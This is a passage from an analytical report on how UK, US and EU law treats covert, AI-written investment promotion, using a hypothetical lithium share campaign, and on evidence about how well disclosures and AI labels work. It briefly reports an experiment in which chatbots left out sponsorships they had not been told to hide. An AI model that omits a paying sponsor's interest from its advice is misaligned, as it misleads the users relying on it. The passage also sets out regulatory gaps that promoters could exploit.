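The marketer also communicates the articles that other people's websites publish, because section 21 covers causing someone else to communicate. The FCA's *PERG 8.6 Communicate* puts the main responsibility on the originator, the person responsible for the overall contents, and treats publishers who carry advertisements as communicating them too. People who only produce material for others to use as advertisements are outside the rule. A freelancer who wrote the lithium articles to a brief would therefore probably not breach section 21,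 even if they knew about the holding. A later section covers whether the developer of a model is in the same position.

In the FCA's view, someone who sends a journalist a press release does not cause the resulting article, provided they have no control over how the journalist prepares and publishes it. So a marketer could send 400 editors a flattering but accurate press release and let them decide what to publish. The drawback used to be that most editors would ignore it, but that isn't a problem with a website that publishes whatever it receives.

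Publishing something for others to find can also count as communicating it. The FCA considers that a person communicates a document if they knowingly leave copies where people are likely to pick them up and act on them. By the same reasoning, a marketer who posts articles mainly so that chatbots will find and repeat them is probably communicating them, even if few people visit the pages.

### Articles that inform without inducing

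The remaining element is the invitation or inducement, for which the FCA applies a two-part objective test. A reasonable observer who knew all the circumstances must think that the communicator meant to persuade people to invest, and must also see the text as an attempt to do so. The headline "Five lithium stocks analysts are watching" probably meets both parts because it implies a recommendation. The statement "this is not an invitation to invest" would be some evidence in the marketer's favour, unless the rest of the article pointed the other way.

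Suppose an article is headlined "Five lithium miners and their licences" and lists each company's location, cash and permits without praising any of them. On its face, the text is not persuasive. Ministers told Parliament they intended to capture only promotional communications, and the Treasury said purely factual information would not count. A prosecutor could argue that the circumstances include 400 such articles and a hidden holding of two million shares. But the observer must see persuasion in the communication itself as well as in the motive behind it, so the argument could easily fail.

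A language model makes this gap easy to exploit because it can write 400 different factual articles for the effort of drafting one. The articles might sell few shares, though, since neutral descriptions barely increased how often people chose sponsored books in the eBook experiment.

The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Financial Promotion) Order 2005 also exempts promotions that identify neither a provider of the investment nor anyone who deals in it. For example, a trade association can praise a type of savings account. The FCA's *PERG 8.12 Exemptions applying to all controlled activities* explains that an article recommending shares in a named company does not qualify, because the company provides its own shares. Praise for lithium in general is exempt, but it would help the marketer's small miner no more than it would help the miner's competitors.

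### Penalties and the limits of disclosure

Breaching section 21 is a crime under section 25 of the Act, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison, a fine, or both. The accused has a defence if they reasonably believed that an authorised person had prepared or approved the content, or if they took all reasonable precautions to avoid the offence. A marketer who published 400 machine-written articles without asking anyone about the rules could not use either defence.

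Disclosure would not make the articles lawful. Even if every one opened with "The person behind this article owns 2,000,000 shares in one of these companies", the marketer would still need approval or an exemption. Section 21 is a licensing rule, so it applies whether a promotion is truthful, misleading or fraudulent. Under the Financial Services Act 2012, it is a separate crime to dishonestly conceal material facts in order to induce someone to buy an investment, and the maximum sentence is ten years.

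Section 21 also applies to communications from outside the United Kingdom if they are capable of having an effect in the country.

### Fair, clear and not misleading

The best-known standard is that a promotion must be fair, clear and not misleading. It binds the authorised firms that communicate or approve promotions, so it does not apply directly to the lithium marketer. The FCA distinguishes illegal promotions, which breach section 21, from non-compliant ones, which come from or through an authorised firm but break the FCA's content rules.

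Each post must comply on its own, so a firm can't correct an unbalanced post with a link to the risks. Required risk warnings must be prominent, and for high-risk investments the platform's design must not hide them or cut them off. A firm that approves someone else's investment promotion must monitor it for as long as it runs and get confirmation every three months that nothing material has changed.

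These rules cover commission schemes. Suppose an authorised trading platform pays a finfluencer £200 for each customer who signs up through a link. The FCA may treat the platform as causing the finfluencer's posts, and so responsible for their content, even if it did not write, commission or see them. The finfluencer also needs approval, and may need authorisation if introducing customers amounts to arranging investments as a business. A platform with thousands of affiliates, each using a model to produce hundreds of posts, would be responsible for far more text than its compliance staff could read. In its guidance, the FCA tells firms to consider how many partnerships they can monitor effectively.

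### The exemption for journalists

The Treasury did not want every newspaper share tip to need approval, so the Financial Promotion Order exempts written promotions whose content is devised by a person "acting in the capacity of a journalist", if they appear in a qualifying publication. The FCA gives "journalist" a potentially wide meaning that includes anyone who contributes to a publication, such as an outside analyst.

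To qualify, a publication must not exist mainly to give investment advice or to lead people to buy and sell securities. Article 54 of the order that lists regulated activities, *Advice given in newspapers etc*, applies this test to the publication as a whole, including its advertisements. A website consisting entirely of share tips would fail, but a football website that ran one lithium article between match reports would probably pass. This gives promoters a legal as well as a commercial reason to use the kind of sports sites that Clickout bought.

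If an article tips the shares of a named company, it must also explain the interest of anyone who counts as its author and who would profit, or whose close family member would profit, when readers follow the tip. The Order counts both the person who devised the content and the person who decided to publish it as authors. Suppose the marketer hires a freelancer who doesn't know about the holding, and the freelancer places the article with an editor who doesn't know either. Neither has an interest, so the Order requires no disclosure from them. The marketer does have an interest but may not count as an author.

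The exemption might protect the marketer too. In a similar situation involving professional firms, the FCA considers that an exemption for the person who communicates also covers the person who caused the communication. A court could still decide that a writer working to a sponsor's brief is not acting as a journalist, or that the marketer devised the content by specifying which company had to appear. Both seem to be better readings of the Order, but its wording does not settle the matter.

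The exemption does not require an author to disclose a holding if the publication has proper systems to prevent undisclosed tips, or if it comes under one of three professional codes. One is the code of the Press Complaints Commission. The Commission closed in 2014, but members of its successor follow a version of the same code. The FCA accepts that an article in a publication under one of these codes keeps its exemption even if it breaches the code. The newspaper's own regulator would then have to deal with the breach.

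The disclosure condition applies only to shares and to options, futures and similar contracts based on shares. A columnist on a qualifying website who owns a crypto token and urges readers to buy it therefore does not have to disclose the holding to keep the exemption. If British law had applied to the crypto articles by the four writers whom Press Gazette could not trace, the lack of disclosure alone would not have lost them the exemption.

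### Platforms, chatbots and crypto

The Financial Promotion Order protects companies that merely carry other people's messages, but not the person who caused the message to be sent. The general exemption covers a "mere conduit" whose main purpose in the activity is transmitting material that others supply, and who does not select, modify or control it. The FCA thinks newspapers normally have enough control over advertisements to lose this exemption. Internet services have a separate exemption that borrows its conditions from e-commerce law. Broadly, a social network that hosts users' posts is protected if it does not know a post is illegal and removes it promptly once it finds out.

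A chatbot that reads the marketer's article and writes a new answer from it does not fit these exemptions well, because it selects the sources and changes the words, and nobody else supplied the text the user reads.

Chatbot messages are also hard to classify as real-time or non-real-time communications. The Order treats a communication made in an "interactive dialogue" as real-time, and a letter, email or publication as non-real-time. A communication is more likely to be non-real-time if it leaves a record that the recipient can consult later, or if the system neither allows nor requires an immediate response. A chatbot's user can reply at once, which suggests that the messages are real-time, but a chat usually leaves a record, which suggests that they are not. The classification matters because some exemptions apply to only one kind. The journalists' exemption, for example, covers non-real-time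 communications, so a newspaper's chatbot might not have the protection that the newspaper's articles have.

Since October 2023 the regime has also covered most crypto tokens. Someone who ran an automated account recommending a memecoin they held would therefore need approval or an exemption if they were acting in the course of business and British readers could see the posts. Crypto firms registered with the FCA under the money-laundering rules can communicate their own promotions. Regulations made in 2026 will tighten the definition of a covered token when they come fully into force. The definition covers tokens that people can transfer to one another, and a token meets that condition if the promotion describes it as transferable, even if it is not.

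### Payment for an article in the United States

In the United States, section 17(b) of the Securities Act of 1933 applies to anyone who publishes or circulates an article describing a security in return for payment from an underwriter, a dealer or the company that issued the security. That person must disclose the payment and its amount (OpenJurist, *15 USC 77q*). The United States has no equivalent of section 21 that requires every promoter to get approval.

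Section 17(b) is broader than section 21 in one way, because it covers an article that only describes a security, "though not purporting to offer a security for sale". If the miner's managers paid for the neutral article about licences, it would need a disclosure, although it might escape section 21. The word "sponsored" would not be enough, because the disclosure must also state how much the company paid.

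Section 17(b) is much narrower in another way, because it applies only if the payment comes, directly or indirectly, from one of the three kinds of payer. In a 2017 brief in one of its own administrative cases, the SEC confirmed that a writer must disclose the existence and amount of payment from one of these sources. The lithium marketer is a shareholder. If the marketer bought the two million shares on the stock exchange and pays writers and websites with their own money, section 17(b) probably does not require anyone to disclose the payments.

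How the marketer got the shares could change that. The Securities Act's definition of an underwriter includes someone who buys shares from the company with a view to distributing them to others. If the miner sold the marketer the whole holding in a private deal, and the marketer always meant to resell it to the public, the marketer may be an underwriter, in which case the websites would have to disclose the payments. The definition of a dealer covers people who make a business, even part-time, of trading securities that others have issued. A marketer who ran a new campaign every month might be a dealer. In all these cases, readers would see the same article and the marketer would stand to gain from it.

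Language models open another gap, because Section 17(b) puts the duty to disclose on the person who is paid to publish. If a company pays a freelancer to write and post articles about its shares, the freelancer must disclose the payment. If the company's chief executive has a model write them and posts them on websites the company owns, there is no paid writer or publisher to make the disclosure. The SEC could argue that the chief executive's salary counts as payment, but the section fits such a case badly. A company that uses invented names on its own websites also hides more from readers than one that hires a freelancer.

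Section 17(b) applies only to securities. In February 2025 SEC staff said that typical memecoins are not securities, so the section usually would not cover a paid endorsement of one.

### Selling after a recommendation

The lithium marketer's main legal risk in the United States comes from general fraud law. The SEC's Rule 10b-5 prohibits untrue statements of material fact, half-truths and fraudulent schemes in connection with buying or selling securities. An SEC or private claim under the rule requires proof that the defendant meant to deceive or was reckless. Section 17(a) of the Securities Act overlaps with the rule and covers the sale of securities.

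If no analyst follows the miner, the headline is false and the case is simple. If every sentence is true, the SEC must show that hiding the holding was itself deceptive. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the part of Rule 10b-5 on misleading statements covers half-truths but not pure omissions. Under that part, the SEC would have to identify a statement that the missing fact made misleading, such as one implying that an independent writer had surveyed the sector. It could instead treat the whole campaign as a fraudulent scheme.

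Older cases on selling after a recommendation help the SEC. In *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963), a registered investment adviser bought shares shortly before recommending them to clients and then sold when the price rose. The Supreme Court held that the adviser had to disclose this, even though nobody had shown that the advice was bad. In *Zweig v. Hearst* (1979), a federal appeals court applied similar reasoning to a newspaper columnist who bought a company's shares at a discount before praising it in print. The court held that the columnist should have told readers about the holding and the plan to profit from their purchases.

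The marketer's position is worse than the columnist's because the 400 articles exist only to create buyers. The plan would be the hardest part to prove, but sales soon after the articles appear are strong evidence of it, as is a brief that asks for "five stocks" when four are there for cover. If the marketer used a commercial chatbot, the prompts may show the plan more clearly than instructions to a freelancer would.

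### Publishers, endorsers and regulated firms

Someone who gives investment advice for pay in the United States normally has to register as an investment adviser. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court considered whether Christopher Lowe could keep publishing investment newsletters after the SEC had revoked his company's registration because of his criminal convictions. The Investment Advisers Act excludes publishers of genuine newspapers and financial publications from its definition of an adviser, and the Court held that this exclusion covered Lowe's newsletters. They gave every subscriber the same general advice and had a regular circulation, and there was no evidence that he had used them to promote shares he held.

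Publishers have relied on that decision ever since, but it does not protect hidden promotion. The Court read "bona fide" in the exclusion as requiring disinterested commentary, not a tout's promotional material. The exclusion is also a defence only to the registration rules, so a newsletter that qualifies can still face a fraud claim. The exclusion is harder to apply to chatbots. A machine-written newsletter sent to 10,000 subscribers resembles Lowe's, but a chatbot that tells a saver what to do with their own pension gives personal advice, which the Court distinguished from publishing. British law is similar in that article 54 does not protect personal recommendations.

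The FTC's rules come from its power to stop deceptive business practices. Its Endorsement Guides call for clear disclosure of any connection between an endorser and a seller that readers would not expect and that would affect how much they trust the endorsement. The lithium articles are deceptive by that standard and by the FTC's policy on native advertising. In practice the FTC leaves most securities cases to the SEC, so its standards matter more for promotions of budgeting apps, trading courses and newsletters than for promotions of shares.

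Regulated American firms have stricter duties. Under the SEC's marketing rule, an investment adviser that pays for an endorsement must make sure the reader learns of the payment and any resulting conflict of interest, and generally needs a written agreement if the payments exceed $1,000 in a year. FINRA's Rule 2210 requires brokers' communications to be fair and balanced, and a senior employee must approve most material for the public before the firm uses it. A broker can also be responsible for a third party's post if it pays for the post, helps prepare it or endorses it. As in Britain, the most detailed content rules apply to firms that regulators already supervise, which do not include the lithium marketer.

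### Recommendations in the European Union

Article 20 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation applies to anyone who produces or spreads investment recommendations, whether or not they work in finance. They must take reasonable care to present the information objectively, and must disclose their interests and conflicts of interest. These include holdings and fees from any source, so the regulation covers the marketer whose payments fall outside section 17(b). Britain kept the regulation after leaving the EU, and the FCA reminds influencers that it applies to their posts.

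The rules can apply to enthusiasts, who often assume that they are exempt. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, warns in *Tips for responsible promotion* (2025) that publicly saying a share will go up or down can count as a recommendation. People who post about an investment they own should disclose their holding, and a line such as "this is not investment advice" does not protect them.

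The legal definition of a recommendation includes indirect proposals when they come from investment firms, independent analysts or people whose main business is producing recommendations. For everybody else, the information must directly propose a particular investment decision. An article called "Five lithium stocks analysts are watching" that never tells anyone to buy would therefore count if it ran on a website that mainly produces share tips. A marketer who produced it for a general news site could argue that it contains no direct proposal. The marketer might lose, since the detailed rules treat people who present themselves as experts and repeatedly propose investments more like professionals, but the legal text is much less clear here than for a tip that ends in "buy".

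The ban on market manipulation in the same regulation closes most of that gap. Under Article 12, it is manipulation to take a position in a share, voice an opinion about it in traditional or electronic media, and profit from the effect on the price without having properly disclosed the conflict of interest alongside the opinion. This closely matches the marketer's plan, and it applies even if the opinion is sincere and the facts are accurate. The regulation also bans attempts, so a campaign that failed to move the price could still be illegal. The maximum fine that national regulators can impose on an individual for manipulation must be at least €5 million, ten times the equivalent figure for a breach of Article 20.

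The EU gives journalists less room than the British Order does. When regulators apply Article 20 to journalism, they must take press freedom and the profession's own codes into account, unless the people concerned profit from the publication or intend to mislead the market. A columnist with a hidden holding would therefore lose this special treatment, while the British exemption can still protect a newspaper tip in the same situation. In Britain, the columnist would still be subject to the retained version of the regulation.

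Crypto tokens fall under a separate regulation, usually called MiCA. It similarly bans voicing an opinion about a token and profiting from it without disclosure, but it has no equivalent of Article 20's general duty for people who recommend investments. Someone who praises a token they own and then doesn't sell therefore faces less legal risk than someone who does the same with a share.

### Paid editorial content

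The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists practices that are always unfair to consumers, with no need to prove that they affected anyone. One is using editorial content in the media to promote a product without making clear that a trader paid for the promotion. In a 2021 case between two German clothing companies, both called Peek & Cloppenburg, the EU's Court of Justice held that the payment need not be money. Letting a magazine use photographs for free could be enough, if there was a definite link between that benefit and the article.

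The directive covers financial services, and a trading platform that paid a news site for a disguised article would be a straightforward case. The lithium marketer's case is less clear, because a court would have to decide that someone selling their own shares was acting as a trader and that the shares were a product as the directive defines it. If the websites ran the articles for free, there would be no payment to disclose. Even if they were paid, a label that mentioned the payment but not the marketer's shares would satisfy the rule.

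### The Retail Investment Strategy

The EU's next rules on finfluencers come in a package of amendments called the Retail Investment Strategy. EU negotiators reached a provisional agreement in December 2025, which the European Commission (2025) said covers a consumer's whole investment journey. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The EU is introducing new requirements for intermediaries and content creators* (2026) reports that the Commission and the Council had wanted more transparency in digital marketing generally, while the Parliament wanted specific rules on finfluencers. The Parliament seems to have prevailed in the text that the Council published on 28 May 2026.

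An investment firm that uses finfluencers will need a written agreement with them, their contact details and control over their activities, according to Mondaq's *New EU rules on finfluencers coming*. Badea (2026) explains in *The EU Rule That Will Reshape Every Broker's Business Model* that the broker becomes legally responsible for the promotion, and finfluencers do not need a licence of their own. The FCA already takes a similar position on affiliates.

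Most of these rules are due to apply 30 months after publication in the EU's Official Journal, which Linklaters' *EU Retail Investment Strategy* estimates will be around the second quarter of 2029. Linklaters did not expect publication before the last quarter of 2026. Matheson's *The Retail Investment Strategy* (2026) records that the Council endorsed the technical text in June 2026 and gives September as the likely date for the Parliament's vote. The rules will make little difference to the lithium marketer, because no investment firm is behind the campaign to be held responsible.

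### Other sponsors

The rules that apply depend on the sponsor. The table covers the main rule on promotions or recommendations in each system. It omits the general law of fraud and manipulation, which could apply to any of these people if they set out to deceive.

| Sponsor and method | Britain: section 21 | United States: section 17(b) | EU: Article 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The miner pays websites to run articles urging readers to buy | Offence without approval | Websites must disclose the payment and its amount | Producers must disclose their interests |
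| An unauthorised fund that bets on a fall pays for articles urging readers to sell | Offence without approval, since selling is also investment activity | Usually not covered | Fund must disclose its position |
| A trading platform pays a finfluencer to praise its app | Finfluencer needs approval, and the platform answers for the posts | Not covered unless the finfluencer describes a security | Usually not covered, since the post recommends no particular investment |
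| An unpaid enthusiast with 500 shares tells followers to buy | Probably not covered unless the account earns money | Not covered | Enthusiast must disclose the holding |

Article 20 covers the widest range of interests, while section 21 covers more kinds of promotion. Section 17(b) requires disclosure in only one of the four cases, but it is the only one of the three provisions that would clearly cover a neutral description of the miner paid for by the miner.

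### Whether a machine wrote the text

None of these rules depends on whether a person or a model wrote the article. The duties fall on people and firms that communicate, publish, recommend or pay. The FCA describes its promotion rules as "technology neutral", and FINRA used the same phrase in a 2024 notice reminding brokers that its rules apply when they use generative AI. The EU AI Act has rules about marking machine-made content, but they concern how the text was made, not who paid for it. The FTC's Endorsement Guides have covered invented people since 2023, because an endorser can be someone who only appears to be an individual. The FTC can therefore treat a video of a fictional saver like a video of a paid actor.

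Using a model can still change the legal result, because some of the rules assume that a person does part of the work. The British exemption for journalists applies only if a person acting as a journalist devised the content. If the marketer types a request and a model writes the article, either nobody counts as that journalist or the marketer does. If the marketer does, they are an author with a financial interest and would normally have to disclose it. The marketer would have a better claim to the exemption if they hired a writer who knew nothing about the marketer's holding than if they used a model.

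The detailed EU rules under Article 20 also require a recommendation to identify those responsible for it, including the people involved in producing it. An invented byline breaks that requirement even if the article discloses the holding.

Rules that depend on intent are harder to apply to a chatbot. In Wu and colleagues' flight test, models often left out a sponsorship that nobody had told them to hide. Suppose a trading app's chatbot recommended a fund without mentioning that the fund had paid the app. The company had asked the chatbot to favour the fund, but had not asked it to hide the payment and may never have read its answers. Under Rule 10b-5, the SEC would have to show that somebody at the company meant to deceive customers or was reckless. It could also use the parts of section 17(a) that require only negligence, and argue that a careful company would have tested its chatbot before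 letting it discuss investments. In Britain, if the company was an authorised firm, the FCA could apply the rule that promotions must be fair, clear and not misleading without proving any intent.

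## What disclosure does and where it fails

Many of the rules on hidden interests rely on disclosures that tell readers who paid for an article or what its author owns. A disclosure protects people only if someone makes it and readers notice it, understand that an interested party is behind the text, and act on that knowledge, usually by giving the text less weight. If the lithium articles carried the words "partner content" in pale grey above the headline, the marketer could claim to have disclosed something, but few readers would see the words and fewer would know that they meant advertising.

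### How often promoters disclose

*The Finfluencer Appeal* (Espeute and Preece, 2024), a report from the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers and analysts, reviewed 110 pieces of content by financial influencers on YouTube, Instagram and TikTok in five countries. Of the 40 that promoted an investment, 21 (53%) carried some disclosure, though with a sample this small the true rate could be anywhere from about 37% to 68%. Disclosure appeared on 19 of the 26 promotions on YouTube but only 2 of the 14 on Instagram and TikTok. Of the 35 pieces that recommended an investment, 7 (20%) carried some disclosure.

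Even 53% overstates how often finfluencers disclosed payment, because the review counted any kind of disclosure. The most common disclosure was that the finfluencer was not a professional financial adviser, which does not reveal whether they were paid. The next most common was that some links "may be" affiliate links, which pay the finfluencer a commission. These statements rarely specified which links paid commission and usually appeared at the end of a caption that viewers had to expand.

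Disclaimers are also rare. Ghadafi and Andriotis (2026), in *UK Finfluencers on TikTok*, searched 13,215 videos that 71 British finfluencers posted between April and September 2024. They found phrases such as "not financial advice" or "do your own research" in 171, or 1.3%. In a follow-up covering October 2025 to March 2026, the rate among finance videos was still below 2%. The search covered descriptions, hashtags and transcripts, so it missed words that appeared only on screen, and nearly two-thirds of the 2024 videos had no transcript. More disclaimers would help viewers little, because someone can truthfully say "not financial advice" without revealing that they own two million shares.

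*Turning Trust to Transactions* (Sun, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that covers marketing of all kinds. It collected 2 million YouTube videos from 2015 to 2024 and followed the links in their descriptions to find those that paid a commission. Of about 140,000 English-language videos with such links, 45.5% had some written disclosure, but only 12.2% clearly met the FTC's standard by explaining the payment and showing which links it applied to. The rate of clear disclosure rose from 5.5% before 2018 to 14.5% afterwards. Channels with more than a million subscribers did worst.

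Ershov, He and Seiler (2025) estimate in *How Much Influencer Marketing is Undisclosed?* that 96% of sponsored posts on Twitter are undisclosed, or 82% under their most cautious assumptions. The share fell only slightly over time, although regulators enforced the rules more strictly. Posts with hidden sponsors look like any others, so the researchers had to infer sponsorship with a classification method, and the exact figure depends on its accuracy. The lithium articles are more like these posts than the cases Sun and colleagues studied, because they have no links that leave a technical trace.

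Disclosure is much more common when the platform adds it automatically. YouTube's shopping feature puts "Earns commission" on each product a creator tags. In 2024, 61.9% of the affiliate videos that Sun and colleagues collected from YouTube's shopping section had clear disclosures, compared with 12.9% of those from a sample of random videos and videos shared on Reddit. Part of the gap exists because the researchers counted the automatic label as clear, and creators who join the programme may also be more careful. But over half of the affiliate videos in the shopping sample relied on the built-in tool alone, which shows that many creators will accept a label that takes no effort. The tool works because YouTube knows about the commission, so a similar tool could not disclose the lithium marketer's holdings, which no platform knows about.

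Evidence that disclosure is improving is thin. A CFA Institute review of 51 Indian finfluencers in 2024 found that 63% did not adequately disclose sponsorships or financial ties. CFA Institute's *Clicks and Credibility 2.0* (2026) gives the figure as 37% for 48 finfluencers in 2025. That would be a large fall, but the newer report does not describe one and still lists poor disclosure among the main problems. The two figures add up to 100, which may be chance or may mean that one of them is the share who did disclose.

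The latest European figure concerns a different kind of statement, the risk warning. Researchers commissioned by Finance Watch, a public interest group in Brussels, examined 59 posts by 15 finfluencers in Germany, Spain, Czechia and Hungary between April and June 2026. *58% of finfluencer posts give weak risk warnings, Finance Watch finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 34 of the posts gave only low-quality information about risk. The researchers chose popular finfluencers and their most-viewed posts, so the figure describes what many people see more than what finfluencers typically produce. Finance Watch commissioned the study to inform a coming law, and wants the EU to ban influencer marketing of retail investments.

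Readers can learn from a risk warning that they may lose money, but they need a payment disclosure to learn why someone wants them to take the risk. The lithium articles could include an excellent warning about small mining companies and still hide the shareholding. The warning might even make the articles look more independent.

### Whether readers notice and understand

Researchers have tested labels mainly on native advertising, usually by showing people a sponsored article and then asking whether they had seen any advertising. The University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize* describes two such experiments by Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans. In one, 242 people each saw an ordinary news story and a sponsored one that quoted an executive of an invented company. Only 17 (7%) identified the sponsored story as advertising.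 Readers were seven times more likely to recognize the advertising when the label said "advertising" or "sponsored content" than when it said something like "brand voice" or "presented by".

In the other experiment, which tracked readers' eyes, 40% of readers looked at the label when it was at the top of the page, 90% when it was in the middle and 60% when it was at the bottom. Only 17% recognised the articles as advertising, so many people must have looked at the label without realising they were reading an advertisement. A more visible position therefore can't solve the whole problem. A label in the middle also has the drawback that readers reach it only after reading half the pitch.

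Amazeen and Wojdynski (2018), in *The effects of disclosure format on native advertising recognition and audience perceptions*, showed a representative sample of American adults a real advertisement, a 515-word article about mobile banking sponsored by Bank of America. They placed it on pages from the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal or Vox, and varied the wording, prominence and design of the disclosure label. Of the 738 people who saw the sponsored version, 9% recognised it as advertising.

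| Feature of the label | Version | Recognised the article as advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Partner content" | 3.4% |
| | "Sponsored content" | 9.8% |
| | "Paid advertisement from" the bank | 12.0% |
| Prominence | Small pale grey text | 5.5% |
| | Large text on a red background | 11.0% |
| Bank's logo | Absent | 6.6% |
| | Present | 10.5% |

Better wording more than tripled the share of readers who recognized the article as advertising, but even with the plainest wording 88% did not. The difference the logo made could be due to chance. In an earlier experiment with 343 people, reported in *The Deceptiveness of sponsored news articles* (Wojdynski, 2016), a logo did raise recognition, but it also led more readers to mistake the label for a separate advertisement and conclude that the article beside it was ordinary news.

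The recognition rates may be somewhat too low. Amazeen and Wojdynski asked whether there had been any advertising on the page, and some participants may have taken that to mean banners, even if they knew who had paid for the article. But the method may also make labels seem more effective than they are, because people who have agreed to read an article for a study probably pay more attention than people scrolling on a phone. Older and less educated participants recognised the advertisement less often.

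The FTC reached a more hopeful conclusion from its own study. According to Manatt's *FTC Tests How Blurred the Ad Lines Are*, staff tracked the eyes of 48 people as they looked at eight sets of pages, half search results and half media sites with native advertising, and found that clearer wording and more prominent labels could greatly increase the number of people who recognised the advertisements. The sample is large enough to show that better labels help, but not to estimate how many readers would still miss a good one.

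Publishers have a reason not to use the best label. People who recognised the banking article as advertising rated the publisher's credibility at 3.9 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.5 among those who did not. A site that labels its paid articles clearly therefore risks its reputation with the readers it informs, while a vague label lets a site avoid that risk and still formally comply. Clickout's sports sites, with their invented reporters, had less reputation to protect and even less reason to label articles clearly.

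The success rates of the steps multiply, so a low rate at any one of them limits the effect of disclosure. Suppose that 53% of promotions carry a disclosure and that 12% of readers recognise a labelled promotion. Then only about 6% of readers know they are reading a promotion. Even if all of them ignored it, a campaign that would have raised the lithium miner's share price by 8% might still raise it by about 7.5%, well above the 4% that the marketer needs when a model writes the articles. If every promotion carried a disclosure, the informed share would double to 12% and the price would still rise by about 7%. The figures come from different settings, so this calculation is only an illustration, but it suggests that enforcing disclosure on every article would leave most of the profit intact.

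### What readers do once they know

*Blending in or standing out?* (2025) reports an experiment with a simulated social media feed in which participants spent less time on posts they recognised as paid. Advertisements they did not recognise got the same engagement as ordinary posts, according to a press release on the study, *How well does 'spon-con' blend in with real social media posts?* Scrolling past a recognised advertisement is easier than deciding how much to believe of a recommendation one has already read.

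The best-known evidence on that problem comes from *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, which Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005. They asked people to estimate the value of the coins in a jar that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Advisers with a better view sent them suggestions. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others when the estimator guessed high. Advisers paid for high guesses suggested about $20 on average when this conflict of interest was secret and about $24 when it was disclosed. Estimators who knew of the conflict discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so their guesses were worse than those of estimators who had not been told.

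Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect the listener to discount what they say. Advisers may also feel that it is acceptable to mislead someone who has been warned. In Inderst and Ottaviani's model, this second explanation means that a wrong sale costs the adviser less. If disclosure eased the adviser's conscience enough to halve the £100 cost in the earlier example, the adviser would recommend the product that pays them more once it had a 30% chance of being right for the client, instead of 40%.

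Neither explanation depends on the writer being human. A marketer who must add a label can ask a language model for a stronger article, and the model doesn't need a clear conscience to exaggerate. In Salvi and colleagues' eBook experiment, the chatbots kept most of their persuasive effect despite the label.

Disclosure can also pressure people to follow advice. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted advice less after the adviser admitted a conflict of interest, but were more likely to follow it. Refusing would have implied that they thought the adviser was corrupt, or would have denied the adviser a benefit they now knew about. The effect shrank when people could decide in private or change their minds later. A reader alone with an article about lithium feels none of this pressure, and a chatbot probably exerts less than a person would.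 Followers who think they know a finfluencer may feel more of it when the finfluencer says that a sign-up link "supports the channel".

Other experiments favour disclosure. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, and those who would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang found in 2009 that disclosure reduced bias when recipients of the advice could also punish the adviser. In a 2021 field experiment led by Susannah Rose, patients learned something from letters about their doctors' financial ties to industry, but trusted their doctors no less and kept their appointments as before.

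Differences in what advisers stood to lose explain much of the disagreement between these results. Disclosure helped when advisers could avoid the conflict of interest or feared a penalty, and it backfired when they could not avoid it and faced no consequences. Established finfluencers are closer to the first case, because they can refuse a sponsor rather than admit to one. The lithium marketer already owns the shares, publishes under invented names, and would lose nothing if readers of one article thought badly of its author.

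*Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing: Scams and Effective Countermeasures* (2025) reports a trial in which the Ontario Securities Commission tested warnings instead of disclosures. About 2,000 Canadians divided hypothetical money among investments, some of them fraudulent. They put 22% more into AI-enhanced scams than into conventional ones. A short lesson on spotting scams cut the money going to fraudulent offers by 10%, and a simulated browser tool that flagged risky offers cut it by 31%.

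The browser tool did better than most labels, probably because it gave readers a ready-made judgement as they were choosing. A payment disclosure states only a fact, and readers have to work out how much the fee or shareholding has biased the text. The trial does not show that a similar flag would work on covert promotion. Someone would first have to discover the hidden interest, and a flag on a genuine company's shares would have to warn about the promoter without implying that the company was a fraud.

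### What an AI label tells the reader

An AI label tells readers that a machine made the content, while a payment disclosure tells them that somebody had an interest in it. Some content needs only one of these. A bank's accurate AI-written summary of pension rules may need an AI label although nobody is selling anything, and a freelancer's paid article praising a mining company needs a payment disclosure even if no AI was used. The lithium articles would need both, because an AI label alone would not tell buyers that somebody had an interest in the content, which is the fact that matters to them.

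AI labels also do little to make text less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues had 1,601 Americans each read an AI-written message about a public policy. The message was labeled as written by an AI, labeled as written by a human expert, or not labeled. The messages moved support for the policies by almost 10 percentage points on average. Nearly 95% of the people who saw a label believed it, but it made no significant difference to how much the message persuaded them. Ignoring the label was arguably reasonable, since an argument can be sound whoever wrote it.

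Headlines are a partial exception. In a 2024 experiment with nearly 5,000 people in Britain and the United States, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found that an AI label made headlines seem less accurate and made people less willing to share them. The effect was similar whether the headline was true or false, and whether a person or a model had written it. It was about a third as large as the effect of labeling a headline false. In stock promotion, such a label would hurt an honest publisher that uses a model for routine reports as much as it would hurt a covert marketer.

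An AI label might even help a sponsor, since the young investors in the FCA's survey trusted AI tools far more than social media influencers. Trust in a chatbot may not carry over to an article labelled as machine-written, but some of these readers could take the label to mean that no one with a personal motive was involved. Another Ontario experiment, from 2024, found no clear difference in how closely people followed investment suggestions from a human adviser and from an AI.

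### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act contains the most detailed labelling rules and divides the duties between developers and deployers. Developers, whom the Act calls providers, must make sure that people dealing with a chatbot know it is an AI, unless that is obvious. They must also mark any text, images, audio or video their systems generate so that software can detect it as artificial. The marking must be as effective and robust as technically feasible. Systems that only help with standard editing, or that don't substantially change what the user put in, are exempt from the marking requirement.

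Deployers must tell the public when images, audio or video are deepfakes, and when a model has generated or altered text published "with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". Text is exempt if it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. People using AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers under the Act, but the lithium marketer's campaign does not fall into that category.

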